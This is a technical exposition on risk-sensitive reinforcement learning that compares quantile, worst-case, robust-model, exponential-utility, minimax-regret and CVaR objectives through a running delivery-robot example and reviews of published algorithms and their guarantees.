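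1. The agent takes an action, usually the one with the highest estimated value and occasionally a random one.
2. If the episode ends in outcome gᵢ, the reward is 1 if θ is at most i, 0 if θ is at least i + 1, and i + 1 − θ in between. Every other step has a reward of 0.
3. Q-learning adjusts the estimate for that state and action toward the reward plus the highest estimate at the next state.
4. The algorithm compares the estimated value of the starting state with 1 − τ. If the value is too low, the threshold is too demanding and θ falls by 1/n, where n is the number of the step. Otherwise θ rises by 1/n.

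The in-between rewards make the value fall continuously as θ rises. With rewards of only 0 and 1, the best success probability would jump each time θ passed a whole number, and might never equal exactly 1 − τ.

In the delivery example, the returns −10,000, 0, 10, 80 and 100 are at positions 1 to 5. At τ = 0.1, A's value is 0.96 when θ = 5, which is above 0.9, so θ keeps rising. Once θ passes 5, a return of 100 counts as only 6 − θ, and A's value falls to 0.9 when θ reaches about 5.06. Rounding θ down gives position 5, a return of 100. At τ = 0.03, θ settles at 3.03, which gives position 3, a return of 10.

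A fractional threshold θ still leads to the right policy. When θ is between k and k + 1, a policy's value is a weighted average of its chance of gₖ or better and its chance of gₖ₊₁ or better. If that average is 1 − τ, the chance of gₖ or better, which is the larger of the two, must be at least 1 − τ, so the policy's upper quantile is at least gₖ. The margin for error in θ can be small, though. At τ = 0.03, C's value is 4 − θ and A's is 0.96, so the agent learns to go out if θ is above 3.04 instead of at 3.03.

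Every change in θ also changes the rewards that Q-learning learns. Gilbert and Weng deal with this by running the two updates on different timescales. In their experiment, the step size was 1/(n + 1)^0.55 for Q-learning and 1/n for θ. After a million steps, the Q-learning step size is about 500 times as large as the one for θ, and the ratio keeps growing. The threshold θ then changes so slowly that it is effectively fixed for the Q-learning updates.

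Steps of size 1/n can be too slow when there are many outcomes. In n steps, the threshold can move at most 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n positions, which is about 14 after a million steps and 17 after 10 million. If it started 100 positions from the correct one, it would need about 10⁴³ steps to get there. Multiplying the step size by a constant would fix this without disrupting the timescales.

Gilbert and Weng tested QQ-learning on a model of the television quiz *Who Wants to Be a Millionaire?* A contestant answers up to 15 questions of increasing difficulty and can walk away with the money at any point. Each correct answer roughly doubles the prize, and a wrong answer loses everything except any amount guaranteed at question 5 or 10. Three lifelines, each usable once, raise the chance of a correct answer.

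They optimized the upper quantile at τ = 0.3, which requires a success probability of 0.7, in runs of 1 million and 10 million steps. The threshold settled near the fourth outcome in the list, and the value of the starting state oscillated around 0.7 by smaller and smaller amounts. This result is partly built in, because the algorithm moves the threshold until the value reaches 0.7. The rewards the agent actually earned are a better check. They also approached 0.7 but stayed slightly below it, because the agent took a random action 1% of the time.

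This is evidence that the two updates can converge together, but it comes from only one small game. Gilbert and Weng don't compare QQ-learning with any other method, or even with a policy that maximizes average winnings.

### Planning with known probabilities

If the probabilities are known, the search for the threshold can be much faster with binary search, which Gilbert and colleagues use. They try a threshold in the middle of the range and calculate the highest success probability by working backwards, with the reward collected so far included in the state. They discard the lower half of the range if that probability meets the requirement, and the upper half otherwise. In the delivery example, it takes 14 rounds to narrow the range from −10,000 to 100 to a width of 1, or at most three if the algorithm considers only the five possible returns.

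They also show that an agent may need to change its behavior over time even when the episode has no time limit. In their example, an agent can either take a guaranteed reward of 1 and earn nothing more, or gamble. The gamble has a 10% chance of earning 1 and letting the agent choose again, and a 90% chance of losing 1 and earning nothing more. The discount rate is 0.9 and the objective is the 0.95-quantile. Always gambling scores 0.1 and always taking the guaranteed reward scores 1. Gambling once and then taking the guaranteed reward scores 1.9, although the agent loses 1 in 90% of episodes.

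Xia and Pan (2025), in *Markov Decision Processes with Value-at-Risk Criterion*, replace binary search with a method that repeatedly improves a policy. It calculates the current policy's quantile, then finds the policy with the smallest chance of a return at or below that value. If this chance is less than τ, the new policy has a higher quantile and replaces the old one. Otherwise, the current policy is optimal.

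In the delivery example with τ = 0.1, suppose the method starts with C, whose quantile is 10. The chance of a return of 10 or less is 0.04 for A and 0.08 for B, so the method switches to A. A's quantile is 100, and no policy returns more than 100, so it stops. With τ = 0.03, suppose it starts with A, whose quantile is 0, and switches to C. The smallest chance of a return of 10 or less is A's 0.04, which is above 0.03, so it stops at C.

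Xia and Pan report that their method for a related problem, optimizing a quantile of the reward per step over the long run, is much faster than testing every possible threshold. With 1,000 states and 1,000 actions, their method took about 22 minutes, while they estimate that testing all 951,511 thresholds would take 103 days. Binary search, however, would need to test only 20 thresholds, which would take about three minutes at the same average of about 9 seconds per threshold.

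They also apply the method to a small electricity grid that stores renewable energy and trades with the main grid. Counting purchases as negative sales, the best 0.1-quantile of the power sold was −1.6, the best median −0.6 and the best 0.9-quantile 0.6. They say they want to make the small grid less dependent on the main one, and they choose the 0.9-quantile for this. This choice is odd when higher values are better, because the 0.9-quantile depends only on how much power the grid sells in its best tenth of periods. A low τ would limit how much the grid has to buy in most periods.

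Li and colleagues (2022) work backwards in a different way, by tracking the quantile level instead of the remaining target. Alipour-Vaezi, Zhong and colleagues (2025) restate the method in *Optimistic Reinforcement Learning with Quantile Objectives*. At each step, the algorithm gives every possible next state sᵢ its own level τᵢ, subject to

Σ p(sᵢ) τᵢ ≤ τ.

The algorithm chooses these levels to maximize the lowest of the resulting quantiles. A state with a level of 1 doesn't count toward the lowest quantile, so the algorithm can ignore a bad state by setting its level to 1, which uses up an amount of τ equal to that state's probability.

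In the jammed-door example with τ = 0.1, the algorithm accepts a return below the quantile when the door jams, which uses 0.07 of the 0.1. The remaining 0.03 has to cover the other 93% of mornings, so the level after the door opens is 0.03/0.93, or about 0.032. At that level C is the best policy, so the robot stays in, as it does with a fixed threshold. This gives another explanation of the inconsistency, which is that a robot using a level of 0.1 after the door opens doesn't account for the 0.07 already used.

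In Xia and Pan's tests on episodes of limited length, their method and Li and colleagues' took similar time on average, but the running time of Li and colleagues' method varied much more between random problems. Hau and colleagues (2024) later developed a Q-learning version of this approach that doesn't require known probabilities and is proven to converge.

### Following the gradient of a quantile

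These planning methods and QQ-learning all need a table of states. Jiang, Hu and Peng (2023), in *Quantile-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning using Two-Timescale Policy Gradient Algorithms*, instead adjust the parameters of a neural network. Let w stand for those parameters and F(x; w) for the chance of a return of x or less. If returns vary continuously, the quantile q satisfies F(q; w) = τ. When w changes, q has to change too in order to keep this equation true, and differentiating it gives

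∇q = −∇F(x; w) / f(x; w), evaluated at x = q.

Here f is the probability density of the return, which measures how common returns near q are. It is hard to estimate, but because it is positive, it changes the gradient's length without changing its direction. Jiang and colleagues therefore leave it out. The remaining factor, −∇F, is the gradient of the probability that the return exceeds q. Their algorithm, QPO (quantile-based policy optimization), is thus REINFORCE with a success signal whose threshold is the current policy's quantile.

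The algorithm estimates that quantile as it goes. After an episode with return G, it makes the update

q ← q + β(τ − 1[G ≤ q]),

where β is a step size and the bracket is 1 if G is at most q and 0 otherwise. With τ = 0.1, q rises by 0.1β after a return above it and falls by 0.9β after any other return. The rises and falls balance when 10% of returns are at or below q.

QPO updates the threshold on a faster timescale than the policy, because the threshold has to track the quantile of the current policy as the policy changes. QQ-learning does the reverse, because its policy has to track the best policy for the current threshold as the threshold changes.

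Jiang and colleagues prove that QPO finds the best policy if the quantile is a strictly concave function of the parameters. (They write "strictly convex", but a unique maximum requires the opposite curvature.) Neural networks rarely satisfy this condition, and without it the algorithm may stop at a policy that is better than similar policies but not the best overall. Xia and Pan criticize QPO for this. They also criticize QQ-learning, which they describe as a policy-gradient method, but the criticism doesn't apply because QQ-learning updates a table of action values.

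A faster version, QPPO, builds on PPO, a widely used method for maximizing expected return. It makes several updates per episode by cutting the episode off at different points and tracking a quantile for each length. This changes the objective to a sum of quantiles of partial returns. Jiang and colleagues prove a bound on the resulting error, but it can be loose. With a discount rate of 0.99, 100 steps and no cuts before step 50, the bound is about 237 times the largest possible reward, even though two returns can differ by at most about 127 times that reward.

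The experiments are more encouraging. In one test, the agent chose at each of 20 steps whether its random reward would be between −1 and 1, −4 and 4, or −9 and 9. The average return is zero whatever the agent chooses, so REINFORCE and PPO learned nothing, while QPO and QPPO learned to prefer the narrowest range. In an investment test, PPO put all the money into the asset with the highest expected return, while QPPO bought assets whose risks offset each other.

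They also trained agents to order stock for a business under three patterns of customer demand. The table shows the profit over 1,000 test episodes.

| Demand | 0.1-quantile, PPO | 0.1-quantile, QPPO | Average, PPO | Average, QPPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 105.93 | 109.45 | 131.55 | 130.81 |
| With random jumps | 136.71 | 155.28 | 166.44 | 165.50 |
| Periodic | 142.40 | 148.56 | 160.49 | 158.81 |

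QPPO raised the 0.1-quantile by 3% to 14% and lowered average profit by about 1% or less. In a harder test with several linked suppliers, QPPO also had a higher average than PPO. PPO maximizes the average, so a well-trained PPO agent shouldn't lose on that measure, and its performance got worse late in training. Part of QPPO's advantage in that test is therefore probably due to PPO being poorly trained.

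### How much experience a quantile takes to learn

A small change in the probabilities of different returns changes their average only slightly, but it can make a quantile jump. A's cumulative probability is flat at 0.04 between returns of 0 and 100, so to know that A's quantile is 100, an agent has to establish that A's chance of failure is below τ. For the difference between that chance and τ to be twice the standard error of the estimated chance, the agent needs about 43 trips at τ = 0.1, 1,500 at τ = 0.05 and 150,000 at τ = 0.041.

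Alipour-Vaezi and colleagues study an agent that learns while it works. They measure its regret, which is the gap between the best possible quantile and the quantile of the policy the agent used, added up over all episodes. Their algorithm, UCB-QRL, estimates the environment's probabilities from experience before each episode. It then considers every model reasonably consistent with the data and follows the policy with the highest quantile under the most favorable model. This optimism makes the agent try actions that might be good.

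They prove that, with high probability, regret over T episodes is at most proportional to

(2/κ)^(H+1) H √(SATH log(2SATH/δ)),

where S, A and H are the numbers of states, actions and steps per episode, and δ sets the allowed chance that the bound fails. Apart from the logarithm, the bound grows with the square root of T, so the average regret per episode shrinks toward zero. The number κ is between 0 and 1 and is meant to be small when the distribution is nearly flat around the quantile.

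The first factor, which is about 2 × 10¹⁴ with κ = 0.1 and 10 steps per episode, makes the bound enormous. Rewards in the model are between 0 and 1, so regret cannot exceed 10 per episode, and the bound improves on that limit only after more than 10²⁸ episodes. Alipour-Vaezi and colleagues say it is an open question whether the dependence on κ can be improved. They also leave to future work how to find the most favorable model and policy efficiently.

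Their definition of κ doesn't seem to capture the difficulty either. It uses the size of the jump in the cumulative distribution at the quantile, which is the probability of getting exactly that value. Suppose a policy returns 0 or 1, each about half the time. Both jumps are about 0.5, yet the median changes from 0 to 1 if the chance of a 0 falls from 0.5001 to 0.4999. An agent would need about 25 million episodes to tell those two cases apart by the same standard as above. The bound therefore appears to need a further condition on how close τ is to a level where the cumulative distribution is flat.

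### Estimating quantiles without optimizing them

Some well-known algorithms have "quantile" in their names but do not optimize a quantile. QR-DQN (quantile regression deep Q-network) is a distributional reinforcement learning method, which means it estimates the whole distribution of returns. It learns many quantiles for each action, using updates similar to QPO's, and then normally picks the action whose quantiles have the highest average. This average estimates the expected return. Alipour-Vaezi and colleagues note that distributional methods typically optimize the expectation.

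Such an agent could easily pick the action with the highest estimated 0.1-quantile at every step, but this is the consequentialist approach, and the robot would go out whenever the door opened. To maximize the 0.1-quantile of the whole episode, the agent also needs to track either the return still needed or the part of τ it has left.

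## Optimizing the worst case, and softer versions of it

Policy A's 0.1-quantile stays at 100 no matter how bad its disaster is, but its worst-case return depends only on the disaster. An agent that maximizes its worst-case return will give up anything to avoid a disaster, even all of its deliveries. With robust models, exponential utility or minimax regret, the agent is still somewhat cautious but gives up less.

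### Replacing the average with a minimum

Heger (1994), in *Consideration of Risk in Reinforcement Learning*, gave algorithms for this criterion, including a counterpart to Q-learning. He worked with costs, so his agent minimizes the highest possible cost. For returns, Du, Wang and Huang (2022), in *Provably Efficient Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, write the rule as the Bellman equation with the average over next states replaced by a minimum:

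v(s) = max min [r + v(s′)].

The maximum runs over actions, and the minimum over every next state that has a positive probability. The algorithm uses only what can happen after each action, not how likely it is, so a disaster with a probability of one in a billion counts as much as one with a probability of one half. In the delivery example, this criterion selects C, with its guaranteed 10, and would still select it if A's disaster were a million times rarer.

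The worst case can be calculated backward without an augmented state, because the lowest possible total is the lowest sum of a next reward and the lowest total after it. The theorem by Marthe, Garivier and Vernade leaves this objective out only because it isn't continuous. Adding a tiny chance of disaster hardly changes the distribution of returns but lowers the score to −10,000. The minimum can also create ties. If the depot door might jam, giving a return of −50, B and C both score −50 from the start of the morning, although C still scores higher once the door has opened.

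Du and colleagues' learning algorithm records the next states it has seen after each action and acts as if there were no others. Its estimates can therefore be too high but never too low. If an action looks better than it is, the agent keeps taking it until a bad next state turns up and the estimate falls.

In the delivery example, such an agent would follow A until its first failure, which takes 25 trips on average, and then B until its first failure, which takes another 12 or 13. Both estimates are then 0 or lower, so the agent stays in the depot for good. A's first failure is harmless 97.5% of the time, so the agent usually gives up on A without learning about the disaster. If A had no harmless failures and the same chance of disaster, the agent would follow it until a disaster happened, which would take 1,000 trips on average.

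Du and colleagues prove that the total regret of this algorithm stays below a fixed limit no matter how many episodes it runs. The limit is inversely proportional to the probability of the rarest next state. They leave open how an agent could tell when it has learned enough, because a next state that hasn't appeared may be impossible or just rare.

### When the worst case is too strict

The standard criticism of this objective is that it is too restrictive. B never has an accident and delivers 92% of its parcels, yet it ranks below C because an undelivered parcel returns 0 and staying in returns 10. The objective can also fail to distinguish between policies. If the model includes any chance of the depot burning down, with a return of −10,000, C ties with A. The ranking therefore depends on which unlikely events the designer included in the model.

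The criticism has less force when a single failure is intolerable and a safe way to act exists. Du and colleagues give the example of an unmanned helicopter that occasionally fails to carry out the planned action because of a sensing or control fault. The operator wants a policy that keeps the helicopter in the air even if the fault occurs, and doesn't need to know how rare the fault is. Similarly, if the delivery robot has to set out, policy B, which has no accidents, has the best worst case.

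This works only if someone knows in advance what can go wrong. A robot that learned by trial and error would find A and B tied at 0 until its first accident. García and Fernández make the same point about exploration in general, that without prior knowledge an agent has to enter a dangerous state before it can label the state as dangerous. Their method starts from a policy known to be safe but mediocre, and adds small random changes to its actions. When the agent reaches a state unlike any in its memory, it goes back to the safe policy. More randomness finds improvements faster but makes damage more likely.

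### Taking the minimum over models

A robust Markov decision process takes the minimum over models of the environment instead of over outcomes. The designer specifies a set of plausible models, each with its own transition probabilities, and the agent maximizes its expected return under the worst one. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, describes this as a game against an adversary who sees the policy and then picks the model. The set can come from data, for instance from confidence intervals around the observed frequencies. *Efficient Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes with s-Rectangular Ambiguity Sets* (2026) calls the decision maker "risk neutral but ambiguity averse", meaning that the agent averages over chance within an episode but assumes the worst about the transition probabilities.

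Suppose the designer knows everything about the delivery example except how many of A's failures are disasters. If a trip ends in disaster with probability q, A's expected return is 96 − 10,000q, which beats B's 73.6 as long as q is below 0.00224. A cautious agent could evaluate A at the upper end of a 95% confidence interval for q. After one disaster in 1,000 trips, the interval extends to about 0.0056, so A scores 40 and the agent chooses B. After ten disasters in 10,000 trips, the interval extends only to about 0.0018, so A scores 78 and the agent chooses A. More data makes this agent less cautious, whereas an agent that maximizes worst-case return rejects A however much data it has.

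The shape of the set matters as well as its size. In the version studied in *Provably Efficient Q-learning for Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the worst model moves a fixed amount of probability σ from the best next states to the worst one. Suppose σ = 0.002 and each trip is a single step. If the adversary can only use outcomes that a policy already has, A drops to 65.8 and B barely moves, so B is best. If the adversary can cause the disaster under any policy, B drops to 53.4 and C to −10, and A is best again, because avoiding the policy that already risks the disaster now gives little protection.

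### Rectangular sets

Grand-Clément shows that with an arbitrary set of models, even calculating the worst-case expected return of one fixed policy can be NP-hard. The best policy may also need memory, because the agent can work out during an episode which model it is in. In one of his examples, the agent repeatedly chooses between two actions. One always leads to a reward of 1 and the other to nothing, but the agent doesn't know which is which. Without memory, it can do no better than choose at random every time, which guarantees an expected return of 2.4 at a discount rate of 0.9. Remembering the result of one random choice lets it stay with the action that works, which raises the guarantee to 4.3.

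Most research avoids these problems by assuming that the set is rectangular. In an (s, a)-rectangular set, the adversary chooses the probabilities for each state and action separately, with no link between the choices. The minimum then breaks up into small problems, one for each state and action:

v(s) = max min Σ p(s′) [r + γv(s′)],

where the minimum runs over the probabilities allowed for that state and action. Backward calculation works again, and the best policy needs neither memory nor randomness. An s-rectangular set is less strict, because it allows links between different actions in the same state. Most of the useful properties survive, but *Robust Deterministic Policies for Markov Decision Processes under Budgeted Uncertainty* (2024) notes that randomizing can then improve the result. According to *Dual Formulation for Non-Rectangular Lp Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025),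 the repeated updates that solve rectangular problems have no counterpart for other sets.

The price is that everything can go wrong at once. In the example with two actions, an (s, a)-rectangular set would let the adversary make both actions lead to nothing, and every policy would score 0. The effect also builds up over a long episode. Suppose a route crosses ten junctions, and the robot gets stuck at each one with an estimated probability of 2%, give or take two percentage points. Going by the estimates, it arrives 82% of the time. A rectangular set lets all ten probabilities be 4% together, which gives 66%. If at most two of the ten estimates are that far off, the answer is 78%. Grand-Clément lists sets with this kind of limit under the name "lightning does not strike twice". (Giving the adversary a fixed budget for the whole episode leads to CVaR.)

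### A percentile over models

Delage and Mannor's percentile criterion is a less strict way to handle uncertainty about the model. The designer assigns probabilities to the possible models and picks a small ε. A policy's score is the highest y such that its expected return is at least y with probability 1 − ε or more. The criterion is easy to confuse with a quantile of the return, but its probability is over which model is true, while a quantile of the return reflects randomness within an episode.

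Suppose there is an 80% chance that A never has disasters and a 20% chance that it has one in every 200 trips. Overall, the chance of disaster on the next trip is still 0.001, and A's distribution of returns is the same as before. Its 0.1-quantile is still 100, and A is still the best policy by that measure. But A's expected return is 96 if it never has disasters and 46 if it does. At ε = 0.1, a model with a 20% chance of being true is too likely to exclude, so A scores 46 and B is best with 73.6. At ε = 0.25, that model can be excluded, so A is best with 96.

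More data can settle this kind of doubt. If A completed 1,000 trips without a disaster, the chance that the worse model is true would fall from 20% to about 0.2%. More data would not change the randomness within an episode. Grand-Clément notes that robust models and percentile guarantees are related. If a set of models contains the true one with probability 95%, the true expected return is at least the robust score with probability 95% or more. But the robust score may be much lower than this guarantee requires, especially if the set is rectangular.

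### Exponential utility

Exponential utility provides a smooth path from the average to the worst case. It is

(1/β) log E[exp(βG)],

where a negative β makes the agent cautious. (The first section called this number λ.) As β approaches 0, the score approaches the expected return, and as β falls toward minus infinity, it approaches the worst case.

With β = −0.001, a return of 0 has a weight of 1 inside the average and a return of −10,000 has a weight of exp(10), or about 22,000. Even after it is multiplied by the disaster's probability of 0.001, the larger weight contributes 22.03 of A's total of 22.93. A's score is −1,000 × log 22.93, or about −3,133. B has no large losses, and its score of 73.4 is almost the same as its expected return.

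| β | Policy A | Policy B | Policy C | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (expected return) | 86 | 73.6 | 10 | A |
| −0.0001 | 78.6 | 73.6 | 10 | A |
| −0.001 | −3,133 | 73.4 | 10 | B |
| −0.1 | −9,931 | 25.2 | 10 | B |
| −1 | −9,993 | 2.5 | 10 | C |
| Minus infinity (worst case) | −10,000 | 0 | 10 | C |

B ranks first from about β = −0.00014 to about β = −0.25, so the designer has a wide range of settings in which the robot delivers parcels without accidents. This range depends on the units of the return. If every return were ten times as large, β would have to be divided by ten to give the same ranking.

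*Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with Exponential Criteria* (Noorani, Mavridis and Baras, 2022) shows that when β is close to 0, the score is approximately the mean plus β/2 times the variance. A negative β therefore acts like a penalty on variance. The approximation becomes inaccurate when a disaster is large and rare. For A at β = −0.001, it gives 35, while the actual score is −3,133.

The exponential of a sum is a product, so exp(β(r + G′)) = exp(βr) exp(βG′), and an algorithm can work backwards by multiplying instead of adding. This is why exponential utility needs no augmented state. Noorani and colleagues use this multiplicative Bellman equation to train an agent from samples. But rare disasters make sampling unreliable. A batch of 100 episodes under A has a 90% chance of containing no disaster, and such a batch typically gives an estimated score of about 96, although the true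 score is −3,133.

### How exponential utility relates to model errors

For negative β, a standard identity shows that exponential utility equals

min { E_Q[G] + (1/|β|) KL(Q ‖ P) },

where P is the distribution of episodes under the policy, and the minimum runs over all other distributions Q. The adversary can replace P with any Q, but pays a penalty that grows with the difference between them. The KL divergence measures that difference, as it did in the penalty for language models. For A at β = −0.001, the adversary raises the probability of disaster from 0.1% to 96%. This lowers the average return to about −9,600, at a penalty of about 6,468, and the sum is −3,133.

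Noorani and colleagues use the identity to bound the chance of a bad return when the environment differs from the one used in training. If no return exceeds M, the policy's score is J, and the new distribution is within a KL divergence of ε from the old one, then the chance of a return of x or less is at most

(M − J + ε/|β|) / (M − x).

For B at β = −0.001 and ε = 0.01, the bound guarantees that the robot fails on at most 21% of trips. The true maximum for a change of that size is about 12%, so the bound is valid but loose. It also doesn't cover new kinds of failure, because the KL divergence is infinite if an outcome that had zero probability in training has a positive probability in the new environment.

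They also tested the method on a simulated cart that balances a pole, training agents with a pole length of 0.5 and testing them with lengths from 0.2 to 0.8. The agent trained on expected return got much worse when the length changed, and the one trained on exponential utility held up better. This is evidence about moderate changes in the physics of a task, but it doesn't show how well the method handles rare disasters.

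### Minimax regret

Worst-case objectives work poorly when one of the possible environments is unsolvable. If one possible maze has no route to the goal, every policy has a worst-case success signal of 0, so a good policy scores the same as a useless one. Minimax regret solves this by comparing each policy's return with the best return any policy could get in the same environment. The difference between those two returns is the policy's regret in that environment, and the objective is to minimize the highest regret over all environments.

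*Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the difference with two small examples. In both, returns from 75 to 100 are successes and returns from −1 to 0 are failures. The first shows where optimizing the worst-case return fails.

| Policy | Environment 1 | Environment 2 | Worst case | Highest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
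| X | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Y | 100 | −1 | −1 | 1 |

No policy can succeed in environment 2. Maximizing the worst-case return selects X, which always fails, because X avoids losing one point there. Minimax regret selects Y.

The second example has five environments and shows where expected return goes wrong.

| Policy | Returns | Average | Highest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady policy | 75 in all five | 75 | 25 |
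| Each of five others | 100 in four, 0 in the fifth | 80 | 100 |

Each of the five other policies fails in a different environment. If all environments are equally likely, each of these policies still has a higher average return than the steady policy, which always succeeds. No other choice of probabilities gives the steady policy the highest average, because at least one of the five always averages 80 or more. Minimax regret and worst-case optimization both select the steady policy.

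### When minimax regret guarantees success

Dennis and colleagues prove that minimax regret makes the right choice in all cases of this kind. Suppose every achievable return is either a failure, between F₁ and F₂, or a success, between S₁ and S₂, with F₁ ≤ F₂ < S₁ ≤ S₂. The theorem has three further conditions:

1. Successes differ from each other by less than the gap between success and failure: S₂ − S₁ < S₁ − F₂.
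2. Failures also differ from each other by less than that gap: F₂ − F₁ < S₁ − F₂.
3. Some single policy succeeds in every environment in which any policy can succeed.

Minimax regret then chooses a policy with the property in the third condition.

The proof uses the policy from the third condition. Where success is possible, both this policy and the best policy succeed, so this policy's regret is at most S₂ − S₁. Elsewhere every policy fails, so its regret is at most F₂ − F₁. Both bounds are smaller than the gap, S₁ − F₂. Any policy that fails in an environment where success is possible has a regret of at least S₁ − F₂ there, so it can't have the lowest maximum regret.

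The first condition is necessary. Suppose successes return between 20 and 100 and failures return 0. Policy A returns 20 in both of two environments, while policy B returns 100 in the first and 0 in the second. The highest regret is 80 for A and 20 for B, so minimax regret selects B, even though it fails in the second environment and A never fails.

A 0/1 success signal always meets the first two conditions, because all successes are equal and so are all failures. The delivery returns don't, because the gap between a delivery worth 80 and staying in for 10 is only 70, while the returns from failures vary by more than 10,000. The theorem also requires each policy to either succeed or fail in a given environment, so it doesn't cover a policy that delivers 96% of the time.

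Minimax regret can still rank the delivery policies when the model is uncertain. Suppose A's disaster probability is either 0 or 0.004, so its expected return is either 96 or 56, while B's is 73.6 in both cases. The robust objective selects B, because B's lowest expected return is 73.6 and A's is 56. Minimax regret selects A, whose highest regret is 17.6, compared with 22.4 for B.

That ranking can depend on options that nobody would choose. If the designer adds a policy with an expected return of 0 in the first case and 90 in the second, the new policy's highest regret is 96, the worst of the three. But adding it raises A's highest regret to 34, while B's stays at 22.4. B now ranks first, although the returns of A and B haven't changed.

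### Training with an estimate of regret

Calculating regret requires the best possible return in each environment, which is usually unknown. Dennis and colleagues' method, PAIRED, uses a second agent's return as an estimate. A program designs environments, and both agents try to solve them. The program's reward is the second agent's return minus the first's, so it gains nothing from an environment that neither can solve. It does best with environments that the second agent can solve and the first can't yet, and these get harder as the first agent improves. If the three reach an equilibrium in which the program and the second agent are jointly doing as well as they can, the first agent follows a minimax regret policy, but training may not reach such an equilibrium.

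The experiments compared PAIRED with a designer that minimizes the agent's return and with randomly generated mazes. The return-minimizing designer's objective didn't require its mazes to be solvable, and agents trained on them learned to solve only short mazes. The test mazes were new to all three kinds of agent and had much longer, more difficult routes to the goal. Five separately trained agents of each kind made ten attempts at each maze.

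| Training method | Solved "Labyrinth" | Solved "Maze" |
|---|---|---|
| PAIRED | 40% | 18% |
| Lowest return | 10% | 0% |
| Random mazes | 0% | 0% |

In a second test, the designer could push on the joints of a simulated hopping robot. When allowed to push at full strength, the return-minimizing designer made the task impossible, and the robot's return fell to zero and stayed there for the rest of training. PAIRED kept the task solvable without a hand-set limit on the strength of the pushes.

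The accuracy of the regret estimate depends on how well the second agent performs. If neither agent can solve a solvable maze, the measured regret is zero, and the designer has no incentive to build more mazes like it.

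## Optimizing the average of the worst cases

With CVaR, the designer only has to choose α, the fraction of worst episodes to average over. At α = 0.1, CVaR selects B in the delivery example. By contrast, minimax regret and robust models require the designer to specify which environments are possible, and exponential utility requires a parameter β whose appropriate value depends on the units of the return.

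Many methods for optimizing CVaR build on the algorithm that Chow and colleagues published in 2015. Their explanation of CVaR as protection against model errors is still useful, but the algorithm doesn't always find the best policy. An older method always does, but it needs a larger table. Methods that learn from sampled episodes discard most of their data.

### Two formulas for CVaR

Chow and colleagues work with costs, so their CVaR is an average of the highest costs. For returns, their first formula becomes

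CVaR_α(G) = max over w of { w − (1/α) E[(w − G)⁺] }.

Here (w − G)⁺ is the shortfall, which is w − G when the return is below w and 0 otherwise. Raising w by one point adds 1 to the first term, but also to the shortfall of every episode that returns less than w. The total therefore rises as long as the chance of a return below w is less than α, and it peaks at the α-quantile. For policy A at α = 0.1, the peak is at w = 100, where the average shortfall is 0.001 × 10,100 + 0.039 × 100 = 14. The score is 100 − 14/0.1 = −40, as before.

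The second formula, known as the dual form, describes an adversary who changes the probabilities of A's outcomes to make the average return as low as possible:

CVaR_α(G) = min over ξ of E[ξG], with 0 ≤ ξ ≤ 1/α and E[ξ] = 1.

The adversary multiplies the probability of each outcome by a factor ξ of at most 1/α, and the new probabilities must still add up to 1. Its best strategy is to apply the full factor to the worst outcomes first, until the total reaches 1. At α = 0.1 the largest factor is 10, which gives the following result for A.

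| Outcome | Original probability | Factor | New probability | Contribution to average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −10,000 | 0.1% | 10 | 1% | −100 |
| 0 | 3.9% | 10 | 39% | 0 |
| 100 | 96% | 0.625 | 60% | 60 |

The contributions add up to −40. For B, the same adversary raises the chance of failure from 8% to 80%, which leaves an average of 16.

To see why the two formulas agree, take any allowed factors ξ and any w. Because ξ averages to 1,

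E[ξG] = w − E[ξ(w − G)].

The last term is at most (1/α) E[(w − G)⁺], because ξ is at most 1/α and returns above w can only make the term smaller. So every average the adversary can produce is at least as large as every value of the first formula. The two are equal when w is the α-quantile and ξ is 1/α for returns below it and 0 for returns above it. Returns exactly at the quantile get whatever factor makes the total probability 1.

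### Spreading the adversary's budget over an episode

In a task with many steps, the probability of an episode is the product of the probabilities of its transitions. Chow and colleagues let the adversary multiply each transition probability by a factor, as long as the probabilities at each step still add up to 1 and the product of the factors along any episode is at most 1/α. They prove that the lowest expected return the adversary can produce is the CVaR at level α. The product of the factors is the ratio of an episode's new probability to its old one. It is never negative, averages to 1 and is at most 1/α, which are the conditions the dual form places on ξ.

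The adversary may need to remember earlier steps to produce every allowed ξ. Chow and colleagues write the factors as depending only on the time, the current state and the next state, which isn't always enough. Suppose an episode consists of two fair coin flips, each adding 1 or 0 to the return. The CVaR at level 0.75 is 2/3, but an adversary that doesn't remember the first flip can't push the average below 5/6.

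With a memory, the equivalence is exact, so A's score of −40 is both the average over A's worst tenth of episodes and A's expected return if all of its failures are ten times as common as the designer believed. Because the adversary has a single budget for the whole episode, it can't make everything go wrong at every step, as it can with a rectangular set of models. But like the guarantee for exponential utility, B's score of 16 doesn't cover kinds of accident that the designer left out, because multiplying their probability of zero still gives zero.

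### Working backwards with a risk level

Chow and colleagues build their algorithm on an earlier result by Pflug and Pichler, which splits the CVaR of a policy into CVaRs from the possible next states. The next states have different levels, so the algorithm adds the current level y to the state. Written for returns, the equation is

v(s, y) = max min Σ p(s′ | s, a) ξ(s′) [r + γv(s′, yξ(s′))],

where the maximum runs over actions and the minimum over factors between 0 and 1/y that average to 1.

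The level changes from step to step because the adversary's limit applies to the whole episode. At level y, it can multiply an episode's probability by at most 1/y. If it multiplies the probability of the next transition by ξ(s′), it can multiply the probability of the rest of the episode by at most 1/(yξ(s′)), so the level becomes yξ(s′).

On the morning when the depot door might jam, a jam has probability 0.07 and gives the robot a return of −50. The level starts at 0.1. The adversary does the most damage by raising the probability of a jam tenfold, to 0.7. This multiplies the probability that the door opens by about 0.32, from 0.93 to 0.3, so the level drops to about 0.032 once the door has opened. At that level C scores 10, B scores 0 and A scores −310, so the robot stays in. The whole morning is worth 0.7 × (−50) + 0.3 × 10 = −32.

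If the door jams, the level rises to 1. At that level the agent would maximize its ordinary average, but it has nothing left to do. In this example, the agent becomes more cautious after good luck and less cautious after bad luck. This makes sense when viewed from the start of the morning, because a jammed morning already belongs to the worst tenth, while only about 3% of the mornings when the door opens do.

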